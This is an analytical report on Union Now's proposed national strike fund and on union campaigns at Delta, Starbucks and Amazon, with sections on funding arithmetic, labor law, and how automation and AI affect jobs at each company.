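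The argument for insurance is also a good argument for making the fund national. Suppose there are 100 new unions with 50 workers each, and each union has a one in ten chance of a four-week strike in a given year, which would cost $100,000. If every union saves for its own strike, together they must set aside $10 million, though on average only ten will strike, at a total cost of $1 million. A shared fund of $2 million, a fifth of what they would save separately, could cover 20 strikes, and the chance of needing more than that in a year is less than one in a hundred.

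The calculation assumes that the strikes are unrelated. But in a national campaign against one company, workers are meant to walk out together, so the shared fund runs out just when all its members need it. A pooled fund is therefore best suited to scattered small workplaces, the opposite of the companies Nelson named first.

The fund's spending alone would not raise union density much. On the probably optimistic assumption that each new member cost the fund only $1,000, $10 million would bring in 10,000 people, while one percentage point of density is about 1.5 million. A larger effect would depend on a few visible wins leading other workers to organize without grants, as wins at the first Starbucks stores did in 2021 and 2022.

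### Earlier funds

"The labor movement hasn't had a national strike fund," Nelson told Wimbish, whose article opens with the same claim but later describes something very like one. In the 1930s, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) ran a central organizing and strike fund, financed mostly by the United Mine Workers and the Amalgamated Clothing Workers, which helped build the auto and steel unions. In 1936, the CIO pledged up to $500,000 for the steel campaign alone, roughly $12 million in today's prices and close to the sum in the example above.

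The CIO used its central money to hire hundreds of organizers, many of them young Communists and Socialists. U.S. Steel recognized the CIO's steelworkers' union in March 1937 without a strike. But the unions also had a new labor law and a friendly president, so it is hard to say how much the money contributed to the CIO's growth. The money came from established unions that could commit large sums at once from members' dues, while Union Now is asking for donations.

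Donors had paid for strikes even before that. Charles Garland set up the American Fund for Public Service in 1922 with an inheritance. The fund gave and lent money to strikers, unions and other radical causes, and closed in 1941.

Today's big strike funds belong to individual unions, which fill them from members' dues. UAW members pay the union about two hours' wages a month. According to The Conversation, the union's strike fund held about $825 million in 2023, enough to pay nearly 150,000 members at the three Detroit carmakers for about 11 weeks. The article notes that a fund this size affects bargaining before anyone walks out, because the employer can see how long a strike might last. A small fund can weaken a union's position, because the employer can just as easily work out when the money would run out.

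The Starbucks union campaign is the closest precedent for what Union Now intends. In June 2022 the baristas' parent union, Workers United, set up a $1 million strike fund for them, although they had no contract and paid no dues. This shows that an existing union can support a new group. At $500 per worker per week, the fund would have covered 80 stores of 25 workers for one week, but the campaign soon grew to hundreds of stores. The Coworker Solidarity Fund opened a separate Starbucks fund that year for baristas facing retaliation and helped more than 60 people.

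That organization is also the best guide to how a donor-paid fund works. It grew out of protests at technology companies, where few workers have unions. Fortune (2022) compared the funds that tech workers were then setting up with union strike funds. It also described one at the video-game maker Activision Blizzard, for employees picketing over the company's handling of sexual harassment claims. In 2021 the Coworker fund paid out $130,000 in 50 stipends. Coworker Solidarity Fund reports that it has now given over $900,000 to more than 300 workers, or about $3,000 each.

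The usual stipend is $2,500 in a single payment, and recipients decide how to use it, with no further obligations. Suggested uses include travel, legal fees, and a phone that the employer cannot monitor. Staff check eligibility, and then a committee of workers, much like the council that Union Now was considering, reviews the applications. Applicants wait up to two weeks for a first answer, have a phone interview, and then wait up to two more weeks, which is quick for a charity but slow for someone with rent due.

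Several other groups raise money for strikers nationally. We Are Somebody, founded by Nina Turner, a co-chair of Sanders's 2020 campaign, asks for donations on its website with the promise of "bolstering strike funds". The Labor Force, which started on Labor Day 2024 with a staff of four, mainly helps workers with online campaigning, according to Tuhus's *'The Labor Force' Working to Strengthen America's Rising Union Movement*. It has also raised money for a strike by baristas at the coffee chain Blue Bottle, as one of its appeals shows. Union Plus, a benefits program for union members, makes strike grants too, but NABET-CWA's *Find Out About Strike Benefits from Union Plus* says they are for members who hold its credit card, so they do little for people still trying to form a union.

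So Nelson's claim that no national strike fund has existed is wrong as stated. A narrower version may be right, because there does not seem to have been a permanent fund, open to workers in any industry, that covers organizing, firings and strikes. Whether one exists now depends on how much Union Now has raised.

### Whether money is the obstacle

Even if the arithmetic is right, lack of money may not be what stops workers from organizing. Employers can close a unionized store or refuse to agree to a contract, and a grant doesn't prevent either. Readers of Naked Capitalism raised this objection in comments on the report on the rally. One argued that underpaid workers need rights they can enforce, and that "unions aren't enough". Brisack, who supports Union Now, also gives evidence for this doubt, writing that firing an organizer frightens everyone else in the company and that the damage is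 done even if that person gets the job back.

Nelson's side can answer that much of the fear is about money. Workers dread being fired because they would lose their pay and health insurance, and delay wears them down because they have bills, while waiting doesn't hurt the company. A grant would help with both problems, and it would let a fired organizer stay in touch with former colleagues instead of taking the first job available. This argument is persuasive for the early stages of a drive, but less so for the contract stage, where a company may be willing to lose far more than any charity could raise and the lack of legal penalties probably matters more.

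### Whether donors will stay, and what they will want

Donations rise and fall with the news, while an organizing drive can take years. In late 2025 or after, the Coworker Solidarity Fund's website listed six funds, including ones for Amazon and Starbucks workers, all marked "Will Reopen Soon". Its funds for Starbucks and tech workers reopen when donations cover at least five stipends, or $12,500, and people are available to review applications. That is a small sum for an organization that has had several years of publicity. A smaller appeal, an online strike fund run by NAH Union for the workers of a telephone helpline, had raised $5,113 from 85 donors, enough to pay ten people for one week.

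Donors can also influence which workers get help without giving any instructions. People give to causes they have heard of, so a barista at a famous chain is more likely to get support than a janitor at a little-known company. A central fund could correct for this by using disputes at famous companies to raise money and spending it on workers elsewhere. Union Now has started by naming famous companies as its targets, but it could still spread the money more widely later.

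Large donors bring a different risk, since a fund that depends on a few of them has to care what they think. EWOC takes money from unions and foundations, but tells supporters in its appeal that it needs more small monthly donors "to stay independent". Union Now's best protection would be a public list of large donors and the workers' council, provided the council had the final say on grants. People's World reported that people commenting on the launch online were already asking where the seed money had come from and who would decide which campaigns to support.

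### Whether workers will see the money

LRI Online predicts they may not, because "Big Labor can't keep their hands out of the cookie jar". It offers no evidence about Union Now, and its clients are employers, who have an interest in workers distrusting the fund. The article also gets the fundraising dates wrong, apparently because it misreads Nelson's timetable. It was published eleven days after the rally but describes the group as four to six weeks into its fundraising.

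The same article advises companies in retail, food service and aviation to assess their "union vulnerability" before the fund is established. This could mean that the consultancy takes Union Now seriously, or just as easily that it sees a new threat as good for business, since such firms sell this kind of assessment.

Still, the question is fair to ask of any charity. Nelson has said that Union Now is keeping its overhead as low as possible, but that statement doesn't show how much the group spends. A fund that paid out $10 million in stipends of $2,500 would have to process 4,000 applications and, if it followed the Coworker model, interview thousands of applicants. Very low overhead could mean slow decisions or weak checks. The most useful number in the group's first tax return will be the share of income that reaches workers.

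### Whether existing unions should pay instead

American unions have money. The UAW's strike fund in 2023 was more than 80 times the $10 million in the example. Unions also pay for organizing beyond their own drives. The AFT, the teachers' union whose president spoke at the rally, announced more than $1.1 million in grants on 30 November 2026 to help 55 local affiliates in 26 states build organizing capacity at work and in communities (AFT, 2026). The grants average about $20,000 per affiliate, enough to pay a part-time organizer for some months.

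Nelson told People's World that it "wouldn't be enough" even if unions spent all their money on organizing, and that they also have to represent their existing members. The second point is stronger. Members pay dues for contracts and help with grievances, and they elect the leaders, so a president who spends heavily on organizing workers at another company takes a political risk. If the Teamsters win at Amazon, other logistics unions also gain from higher standards, but only the Teamsters have paid. A common fund is one way to share the cost, which is why the CIO had one. This reasoning supports a fund that unions pay into more than one that relies on donations.

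Foundations and governments have larger budgets than most of the groups described above, but their money is for narrower purposes. The LIFT Fund, which makes grants to worker groups, was giving away about $2 million a year when a group of foundations proposed a $20 million plan to expand it, according to KTAR's *Foundations embrace organized labor with $20 million plan*. *Government Funding for Worker Organizations* (2026), from the Harvard Center for Labor and Just Economy, says California spends about $25 million a year on grants to more than 70 worker centers and labor councils. The grants pay for teaching workers their rights. A state that used such grants to pay strikers would be taking a side in private disputes, and employers would challenge it in court. A few states, including New York and New Jersey, do let strikers collect unemployment benefits, though.

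If Union Now raises a large sum from the public, unions could respond by cutting their own spending on organizing, leaving workers no better off. The simplest safeguard would be to require matching money, so that a union asking for $100,000 for a campaign puts in $100,000 of its own. This would also test how many of the unions that "expressed interest" in April are prepared to pay. The rule would need an exception for workers who don't yet have a union behind them, since existing strike funds help them least.

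## Delta before a union vote and Starbucks without a contract

Nelson's early targets for Union Now include Delta and Starbucks, where union campaigns have stalled at different stages. Delta's flight attendants have not yet collected enough authorization cards for a vote, while baristas have won votes at hundreds of Starbucks stores but still have no contract.

### Counting cards at Delta

Delta has nearly 30,000 flight attendants and is the only major American airline where they have no union. The Association of Flight Attendants (AFA), Nelson's union, started its current drive in November 2019, a few months before the pandemic. It needs cards from more than half of the attendants, and each card expires after a year. Attendants must sign a paper card and mail it in, according to Marketplace's *Delta flight attendants remain without a union but advocates are hopeful* (2024).

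In June 2025 the union collected over 1,000 cards, its record for one month, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flight attendants union says summer storms drove record Delta signatures* (2025). Storms had disrupted flights, and an organizer said that attendants were sleeping on lounge floors and working days of up to 24 hours. If Delta has 29,000 attendants, the union needs about 14,500 valid cards. Twelve months at that pace would bring in roughly 12,000, or 41 percent of attendants, leaving the union about 2,500 short.

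The same arithmetic casts doubt on the union's earlier forecasts. Nelson hoped to file for an election before November 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and told Marketplace that she expected a vote by the end of that year. In November the union claimed it would have enough support within weeks, according to One Mile at a Time's *Delta Warns Of "Inner Turmoil" From Flight Attendant Unionization Efforts*. But if no earlier month had brought in more than about 1,000 cards, the union cannot have held many more than 12,000 valid ones at the time. Either the record covers something narrower, such as first-time signers, or the claim was too optimistic.

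The expiry rule has set back the Machinists union, which is trying to organize Delta's 20,000 ramp and cargo workers. The union had collected 10,000 cards by early 2025, but a third had expired, leaving about 6,700, or a third of the workforce. Hiring also raises the number of cards needed, by 500 for every 1,000 new flight attendants. Delta was taking applications for its 2027 training classes by September, according to *Delta Hiring Flight Attendants for 2027* (Vasile, 2026).

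The AFA has not published a card total. In late September 2026, it was still asking attendants on its campaign website, Delta AFA, to request and sign cards. No election filing had been found by early December.

### Earlier votes

The AFA lost elections at Delta in 2002, 2008 and 2010. In the first two, the rules counted anyone who didn't vote as a no, so the union needed yes votes from a majority of all attendants. The National Mediation Board dropped that rule in 2010. By then Delta had merged with Northwest, whose attendants had a union, and the AFA lost by only about 300 votes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *100 years (mostly) union-free* (2025).

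According to Delta's announcement, which eTurboNews published, 53 percent of 18,760 voters rejected the AFA. That would be a wider margin, of more than 1,000 votes. Both figures can be right if Delta counted ballots for other unions as votes against the AFA.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that in 2015 the Machinists filed for an election among the flight attendants and then withdrew. According to Delta, a dismissed filing blocks another for a year, so a union risks that delay if it files with too few valid cards.

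Allison Ausband, Delta's chief people officer, says four unions have lost twelve votes in 20 years, across all the company's work groups. She takes this as proof that employees prefer to deal with Delta directly. But seven of those votes followed the Northwest merger, so they were more like one decision than seven separate ones. A union's 300-vote loss in 2010 is also weak evidence of what flight attendants want 16 years later.

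### Pay without a contract

Some attendants prefer to have no union. One told Marketplace that she came home crying from exhaustion after an 18-hour day, and that her manager took the next day's trip off her schedule and kept in touch. She asked for anonymity because she feared retribution from colleagues. Another attendant chose Delta in 2015 partly because it had no union, but changed his mind after a few years of what he called "zero accountability" from the company. He asked for anonymity because he feared losing his job.

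Delta also gives its employees financial reasons not to unionize. Delta (2026) announced a 4 percent raise in May, the fifth in five years, costing $500 million a year. In February the company paid out $1.3 billion in profit sharing, which Delta describes as more than the rest of the industry combined. Employees receive 10 percent of the first $2.5 billion in profit and 20 percent of anything above that. The payout averages $13,000 across roughly 100,000 employees, though higher-paid employees get more.

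Unions contributed to these benefits. Delta's unionized pilots negotiated profit sharing while the company was in bankruptcy, and Delta then extended it to everyone. Delta was the first U.S. airline to pay flight attendants for boarding time, but Ted Reed, a veteran aviation reporter, told the Atlanta paper that unionized airlines were already discussing it in their slower contract talks. Reed said Delta keeps unions out by paying better.

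Contracts at other airlines push up Delta's wages, and a Delta attendant pays no dues, so she can reasonably decide against a union if she considers only pay. But she has no contract to stop Delta from cutting those benefits, and her wages get this push only as long as attendants at other airlines keep bargaining.

### Delta's messages and the senators' letter

Delta uses posters and emails as well as pay to discourage unionizing. Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Leads Senate Effort Urging Delta Airlines to Respect Union Organizing Rights* condemned a 2019 company poster suggesting that employees would do better to spend union dues on a video-game system. Michael Bearman, an attendant on the campaign's steering committee, told Marketplace that managers' emails and lounge posters repeated the line "Don't risk it, don't sign it." In April 2025 Delta told its attendants by email that the union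 campaign would bring "lots of inner turmoil", according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Delta Air Tells Flight Attendants That Unionizing Will Bring Lots of Inner* (2025).

More than 170 members of Congress asked Delta in June 2026 to sign a neutrality agreement, a promise not to campaign against a union, according to the Congressional Labor Caucus' *Labor Caucus Calls on Delta Air Lines to Respect Workers' Rights* (2026). On 9 September, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey made a similar request to Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian. Warren's *Warren, Markey Urge Delta Air Lines CEO to Remain Neutral* lists allegations that Delta threatened flight attendants' future pay and benefits and ran a website presenting union cards as a risk. The most serious charge, which rests on one attendant's account, is that Delta told trainees not to discuss a union on board and encouraged them to report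 colleagues who mentioned one.

Delta replied that it "maintains a strict non-interference policy" and does not tolerate intimidation of any employee, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The company presumably means that it argues without coercing anyone, since the emails and posters show that it has not stayed silent.

The Railway Labor Act forbids airlines to "interfere with, influence, or coerce" employees in choosing a representative. The senators read this as a duty to be neutral, but in 1930 the Supreme Court interpreted "influence" more narrowly, as pressure and not ordinary communication. Delta may therefore tell attendants that it pays more than United, but it may not threaten to take away their profit sharing if they unionize. The senators say that Delta presents raises as a reward for staying union-free, which could be legal or illegal depending on the wording.

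Enforcement is weak before a union files for an election. When the AFA challenged the 2010 result, the National Mediation Board said it ordinarily considers only conduct from the year before the filing. If the AFA filed in December 2026, the "inner turmoil" email would already be too old to count. The letters from Congress have no legal force, so their main effect is publicity.

### The case against the union

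David Guenthner answered the senators in a November guest column in the Atlanta paper, *Feds should not control what flight attendants can hear from Delta* (Guenthner, 2026). He runs Workers for Opportunity, an advocacy group that belongs to the free-market Mackinac Center. He argues that attendants should hear from both sides, and that they would hear only the union's sales pitch if management were forced to stay silent. He says Delta's attendants have higher base pay and profit sharing than those at American and United, and that bargaining starts from scratch and can take years. He adds that the AFA would gain about $17 million a year in dues.

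The point about delay is the strongest. AFA members at Frontier Airlines picketed Atlanta's airport in November after two years of talks without a raise, according to Aero Crew News' *Frontier Flight Attendants Picket Atlanta Airport Over Two-Year Contract Stalemate* (2026). Their last contract dates from 2019. Frontier is much less profitable than Delta, but nothing would oblige Delta to keep giving annual raises while it negotiated a first contract. An attendant on $60,000 who missed two 4 percent raises would have earned about $7,300 less after two years, unless the contract made up the difference.

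The dues are a weaker objection. The $17 million comes to $586 a year for each of 29,000 attendants, less than a quarter of what one 4 percent raise would add to the same salary. The organizers also complain mostly about discipline they cannot appeal, last-minute reassignments and hours spent waiting for a hotel room, which Guenthner's pay comparison doesn't address.

### What money could do for the Delta campaign

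Union Now could pay attendants to fly less and spend the time talking to colleagues. If it paid ten of them $500 a week and each brought in five extra cards a week, they would collect 2,500 cards over 50 weeks for $250,000, enough to close the gap left by a year of record months. The weak point is the assumption that so many undecided attendants would sign if somebody asked them. A union that expects $17 million a year in dues also has good reason to spend the $250,000 itself, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main thing delaying the vote.

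Legal help might do more, because few attendants could afford the federal lawsuit that an airline worker fired for organizing usually has to bring. A promise to pay for a lawyer could reassure attendants who are afraid to sign a union card. But money cannot extend the time a card stays valid or lower the number of signatures needed for an election, and it will not persuade someone who is content with Delta.

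### AI in the cabin

Federal rules protect a minimum number of cabin jobs, because software does not count toward the flight attendants an airline must have on board. An aircraft with more than 100 seats needs two attendants plus one for every 50 seats, or part of 50, above 100, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), so a plane with 180 seats needs four. If the airline used more attendants in its evacuation demonstration, it generally has to fly with that larger number.

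The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still lower the minimum. In 2017 it let Delta fly its Airbus A330s with six attendants, which can leave two emergency exits unattended, according to *Senators Duckworth and Baldwin Scrutinize FAA Minimum Crew Standards* (2026) from APFA, the union for American Airlines' flight attendants. APFA says United and American later won similar reductions on their Boeing 787s. None of these reductions involved AI. To approve American's reduction, the FAA relied on earlier computer analysis and a partial drill with seven attendants and 11 observers, none of whom went down a slide. APFA is defending its members' jobs as well as safety, but an unattended exit is a real concern. The AFA wants at least one attendant for every door on widebody jets, Aviation A2Z reported.

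Airlines often carry more than the minimum crew to serve passengers, and the rule does not protect those extra jobs. In May 2026, Delta stopped serving snacks and drinks in the main cabin on flights of 250 to 350 miles, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). This affected nearly 500 flights a day, though Delta added service on longer ones. The change probably affected the work of more flight attendants than any AI system Delta has announced.

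Delta uses AI mostly outside flight attendants' work. Its Concierge assistant, which Delta opened to all members of its frequent-flier program in August 2026, can cancel a flight and request a refund, work that would otherwise go to a reservations agent. Delta also uses AI to process pilots' safety reports, according to its sustainability reporting. The Star Tribune's *Delta introduces AI concierge services, YouTube and sports gaming on in-flight screens* reports that flight attendants have phones that show them information about passengers, and that Delta has used AI for years to help manage its fleet and crews.

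AI has had little effect on cabin jobs so far, and Delta is still hiring. AI could matter most in crew scheduling, because scheduling determines who gets reassigned when a storm hits. But in 2025, the unions for Delta's pilots and dispatchers blamed "antiquated" IT systems and tight staffing for leaving employees stranded.

### Starbucks after the votes

Baristas in Buffalo formed the first union at a company-run Starbucks store in December 2021. Their union, Starbucks Workers United, says it has more than 12,000 members and has won elections at nearly 700 stores. That is about 7 percent of the roughly 10,000 stores Starbucks runs in the United States, though the share may be somewhat lower because the union's count may include stores that have since closed.

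No Starbucks store has a first contract. The union was still demanding one in mid-November 2026, according to the New York City Central Labor Council's *'Boycott Starbucks' Coffee Truck Tour Launches in New York City* (2026), and no report of an agreement had been found by early December.

The two sides made progress in 2024 on clauses that cost little, but then disagreed over pay. In December 2024, Starbucks said the union's proposals would raise the minimum wage of its hourly workers by 64 percent immediately and by 77 percent over a three-year contract. In April 2025, union delegates voted down an offer that guaranteed raises of at least 2 percent a year. For a barista who earns $18 an hour and works 25 hours a week, a 2 percent raise is $9 a week, probably too little to keep up with inflation. The union also wants better staffing, more hours for people who need them, and a settlement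 of hundreds of unfair labor practice charges. Starbucks says that its pay and benefits average about $30 an hour and that the union walked away from the talks.

A raise for union members alone would cost Starbucks little. An extra $1 an hour for 12,000 baristas working 25 hours a week comes to about $16 million a year, and the company's annual revenue is more than $35 billion. But Starbucks would find it hard to pay union stores more without matching the raise elsewhere or encouraging workers at other stores to unionize. The same raise for all of its roughly 200,000 American store employees would cost $260 million a year. This helps explain why the company might hold out against a small union for years.

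### Strikes and the boycott

The union struck again on 13 November 2025, Red Cup Day, when Starbucks gives away reusable cups. Over 1,000 workers at 65 stores planned to walk out, according to an Associated Press headline on Fortune's *Strikes* page. The strike spread to more stores, and Sanders and Mamdani joined a picket line in December. As of late August 2026, it was the union's largest and longest strike, according to Jacobin's *Starbucks Workers Are Calling for a Nationwide Boycott* (2026). Baristas told the magazine that Starbucks briefly seemed ready to bargain, then resumed stonewalling.

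A strike at 65 stores affects fewer than 1 percent of Starbucks's American stores, and customers can often walk to another one. The company reported that sales at established American stores rose 4 percent in the quarter that included the walkout. Starbucks may have lost some business to the strike, but not enough to force an agreement.

Starbucks Workers United called its first boycott in August 2026, according to *In First, Starbucks Workers United and Its 12,000 Members Call for Boycott* (Zhang, 2026). In *Starbucks workers, on full mobilization, roll out plans for national boycott*, Gruenberg (2026) attributes the decision to four years of stalling by Starbucks and what he calls a record number of labor-law violations. In November baristas took a coffee truck to New York's City Hall, with stops in Atlanta, Chicago and Los Angeles to follow. All of these accounts come from the union's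 side.

The boycott makes sense for the union because it can reduce sales at the 93 percent of stores where the union has no members. It also requires no strike pay, although a store with fewer customers may cut baristas' hours. The Central Labor Council reports that dozens of politicians, unions and customers make a pledge every week, but there is no good evidence yet of how much the boycott has reduced Starbucks' sales.

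### What money could do for baristas

At $500 a week each in strike pay, $10 million would support 1,000 striking baristas for 20 weeks, but all 12,000 for only 12 days. Most Starbucks stores would stay open in either case, so a larger strike fund would help workers hold out without putting much more pressure on the company.

Organizing more stores would do more for the union's bargaining power, but it is slow. The union has won nearly 700 elections in five years. It would need about 1,300 more wins to reach 20 percent of the company's stores, which would take another nine years at that rate. Grants that replaced the income from a second job might speed this up, but they would not change the minds of baristas who do not want a union, and some who might want one will leave before they can vote.

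Staff turnover makes delay especially useful to Starbucks. If half of a store's employees left each year, regardless of how long they had worked there, only about one in 16 of those who voted four years ago would remain. Newer employees leave faster, so more of the original voters probably stay, but a union still has to keep winning over new employees.

Legal aid would matter less at Starbucks than at Delta, because NLRB lawyers prosecute unfair labor practices at public expense. Extra lawyers would not speed up the board's decisions, and the board has no power to impose contract terms.

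### Software behind the counter

Software affects a barista's day more than a flight attendant's, mostly through the pace of work. Customers place about three in ten of Starbucks' American orders in its app. The app takes over part of the cashier's job, but baristas still have to make the drinks, and app orders can arrive in bursts while people are waiting at the counter. In 2025 Starbucks introduced Smart Queue, an algorithm that sets the order in which baristas make drinks for the app, the drive-through and the counter.

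Scheduling software has a more direct effect on income. It forecasts how busy a store will be and how many hours of labor it will need, and managers use the forecast to schedule shifts. If the forecast is too low, baristas earn less and work harder shifts. Managers and company policy also determine the hours. In December 2025, Starbucks agreed to pay about $39 million to settle New York City's charges that it had broken the city's predictable scheduling law. Most of the money went to workers, who got it without a union contract.

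The clearest example of generative AI is Green Dot Assist, which Starbucks announced in June 2025 and began testing in 35 stores. Baristas can ask it on a tablet how to make a drink or fix a machine, instead of searching a manual. It may shorten training, but baristas still make the drinks.

Starbucks has backed away from using machines to save on staff. Brian Niccol, the chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that the company had been wrong to cut store labor in the hope that equipment would make up for it. A few months later, Starbucks promised to spend more than $500 million on additional staffing over the following year. There is no sign so far that AI has eliminated many barista jobs.

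Current Affairs' *Why Starbucks Workers Are Asking You to Boycott* lists stressful workloads among the baristas' grievances, along with union-busting and the chief executive's pay. A contract could address the workload that app orders add by requiring more staff when those orders rise, or by letting a short-staffed store pause them.

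## Organizing Amazon while it automates

Nelson also named Amazon as an early target for Union Now. Its warehouse workers and drivers are trying to unionize while the company automates more of their tasks. None of its U.S. warehouses has a union contract.

### The vote at JFK8 and the legal fight since

In the spring of 2022, workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted 2,654 to 2,131 for the Amazon Labor Union. No established union backed it, and its organizers recruited colleagues at a bus stop outside the building, according to Keating in *NLRB Clears Path for Amazon to Challenge Staten Island Union Certification*. Amazon now says in court that the union "narrowly prevailed", while the union cites a margin of almost 11 percent of the ballots, as Kingston (2026) reported in *NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain with Staten Island workers*. The union's figure is right,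 but fewer than a third of the roughly 8,300 eligible workers voted yes.

Amazon has not lost another warehouse election in the United States. Workers rejected unions at a second Staten Island building and in Bessemer, Alabama. In 2025 workers in Garner, North Carolina, voted no by about three to one.

Amazon objected to the JFK8 result, alleging misconduct by the union and the NLRB's regional office. The NLRB rejected the objections and certified the union. Amazon then refused to bargain so that it could take the dispute to court. The NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain on 1 April 2026, four years to the day after the union's victory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Amazon, Union Set Up Venue Fight In Bargain Order Dispute* that Amazon and the union filed competing court challenges within two weeks.

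The case is now before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans that often rules against federal agencies. The NLRB has urged the court to reject Amazon's challenge, according to Law360's *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

Amazon's delay does not, however, count toward the one-year wait before workers can petition to remove the union. The Board ruled that the year will begin only when Amazon starts bargaining in good faith.

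The union joined the Teamsters in 2024, and Connor Spence, who spoke at the April rally, became its president soon afterwards. The union had won an election with very little money but could not force Amazon to negotiate. *The New York Times* reported at the time that the Teamsters had set aside $8 million for organizing at Amazon and had a strike fund of more than $300 million. A grant from Union Now would therefore help this union less than one with no parent union. Shortly before the bargaining order, the Teamsters reached a settlement that stopped Amazon from deducting leave when workers strike, according to The Stand's *Amazon Teamsters win first bargaining order against company* (2026).

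### A contract in Canada

More than 700 Amazon workers in Delta, British Columbia, got the company's first union contract in North America in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026). The province's labor board certified their union, Unifor, in July 2025 even though the workers had not won a vote, because it found that Amazon had broken the law so seriously that a fair vote was unlikely. An arbitrator then set the contract's terms, which is roughly what the PRO Act would allow in the United States.

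Amazon is asking a court to block the contract. The company says that the workers never voted on it, that some of them want to remove the union, and that the terms are largely what they already had. If the terms are largely the same, dues of up to C$1,064 in the first year could leave some workers with less money, but the contract would still prevent Amazon from changing those terms on its own until November 2029.

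A union contract cannot protect jobs if the company leaves. In January 2025 Amazon announced that it would close all seven of its warehouses in Quebec, including one whose workers had unionized the year before. Amazon denied that the union was the reason.

### Who employs the drivers

Most people who deliver packages in Amazon's vans, the job Jerome Sloss described at the rally, work for small contractors that Amazon calls delivery service partners. In 2024 these companies had more than 275,000 drivers, according to ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer*. The Teamsters argue that Amazon is also the drivers' employer because it sets their routes and delivery targets and monitors their work. If the union is right, Amazon has to bargain with drivers who unionize; otherwise, those drivers can bargain only with a contractor that depends on Amazon for its income.

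In Palmdale, California, the delivery contractor Battle-Tested Strategies recognized the Teamsters as its drivers' union in 2023. Amazon ended the company's contract that June, and 84 drivers lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery drivers at third-party company in Palmdale are Amazon employees, NLRB finds* (2024). Amazon says the contractor had repeatedly violated safety rules and used vehicles with faulty brakes. In Skokie, Illinois, about 100 drivers voted for the Teamsters and went on strike, and Amazon ended its contract with their employer too, according to Kingston's *Teamsters say NLRB decision undercuts Amazon delivery ownership model, could boost unionization*.

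Two NLRB regional offices agreed with the union that Amazon was a joint employer, but neither finding set a precedent. Eidelson (2026) reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that by 2026 President Trump had put a former Amazon lawyer in charge at the agency. In April the agency's general counsel agreed to settle the Palmdale case, and an administrative judge later approved the deal over the Teamsters' objections. Each of the 84 workers gets two weeks' pay, and Amazon does not admit to being their employer. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* put the total at about $250,000, assuming wages of $1,500 a week. The Teamsters asked to appeal.

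The union has since turned to New York's state and city governments for help with the drivers' campaign, according to Law360's *NYC In Spotlight Of Teamsters Latest Amazon Push*.

### Claims of recognition in late 2026

The Teamsters continue to announce new members at Amazon. On 5 October 2026 the Teamsters (2026) said that over 500 drivers in Torrance, California, had joined and were demanding recognition. Two days later, according to another announcement (Teamsters, 2026), drivers in Woodside, Queens, joined Local 804, the branch Sloss belongs to. The union also said in October that it had been joined by a group of drivers in Merrillville, Indiana, who move trucks around an Amazon site and whom Amazon employs directly.

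In *Teamsters say they've organized Amazon employees in Indiana*, Kingston (2026) reports that Amazon called the Indiana claim part of a "false narrative" and said the Teamsters were not "a certified bargaining representative at a single Amazon facility". Amazon is right that the NLRB has no record of an election in Merrillville, where the union apparently relied on signed cards. But its broader statement is misleading, because the NLRB certified the Amazon Labor Union at JFK8 and has ordered Amazon to bargain with it as part of the Teamsters.

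Signed union cards have produced one legal victory, in San Francisco. *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters* (Dent, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that Amazon had broken the law by refusing to recognize a union there. Amazon is appealing, which could give the Board's Republican majority a chance to overturn *Cemex*, the 2023 decision that made bargaining orders easier to get. Overturning it could hurt organizers at other companies.

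The union therefore has one certified warehouse, several groups whose recognition Amazon disputes, and no American contract.

### What the robots can and cannot do

Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees worldwide. Most of the robots carry things. Low machines slide under shelves and bring them to workers, who used to walk to the shelves and still pick out the items. Only a few thousand of the robots have arms that can grasp goods or packages, though Amazon expects to more than double that number in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of an *Ars Technica* interview with Amazon's head of robotics.

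Picking single items from a crowded shelf is harder for a machine than moving the shelf. In early 2025 Amazon tested Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, on 6,561 requests. The arm tried 5,157 of them and succeeded with 4,690, which BTW Media points out is 90.9 percent of its attempts but only 71.5 percent of the requests. People handled most of the rest, and the shelf sometimes made an extra trip to reach them. If every item had the same chance of success, Vulcan could pick both items in a two-item order only about half the time. The arm has probably improved since, and Amazon plans to use it more widely in 2027.

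Some of Amazon's automation projects fail. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. By February Amazon had stopped using the system, though it said it would keep using the underlying technology. Amazon is also working on "fully automated" delivery stations, the buildings where drivers load their vans, according to an internal document described in *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026), but these stations would still need drivers.

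### Jobs cut, hiring avoided and tasks changed

In October 2025 Weise (2025) reported in *The New York Times* on internal Amazon documents about automation. Amazon's robotics team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and about 600,000 by 2033. Fortune (2025) gives the saving as about 30 cents on each item. The team's long-term goal was to automate 75 percent of operations. (Robots already assist with about 75 percent of deliveries, but that figure includes packages that people also handled.)

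These figures are for people Amazon would avoid hiring, not employees it would dismiss. Headlines about "replacing" half a million jobs blurred the difference. Amazon said the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring plans. It also planned record hiring for Christmas 2026, according to *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026). That does not refute the documents, because a growing company can hire more temporary workers in December and still need fewer people per package.

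One warehouse in the documents shows how avoided hiring and job cuts can happen together. The site in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, had about 4,000 workers. After Amazon installed new robots, it was to handle 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. That volume would have taken about 4,400 workers without the robots, so Amazon could need as many as 1,600 fewer workers than it otherwise would, through 400 avoided hires and the loss of 1,200 existing jobs. Amazon said the final number could change.

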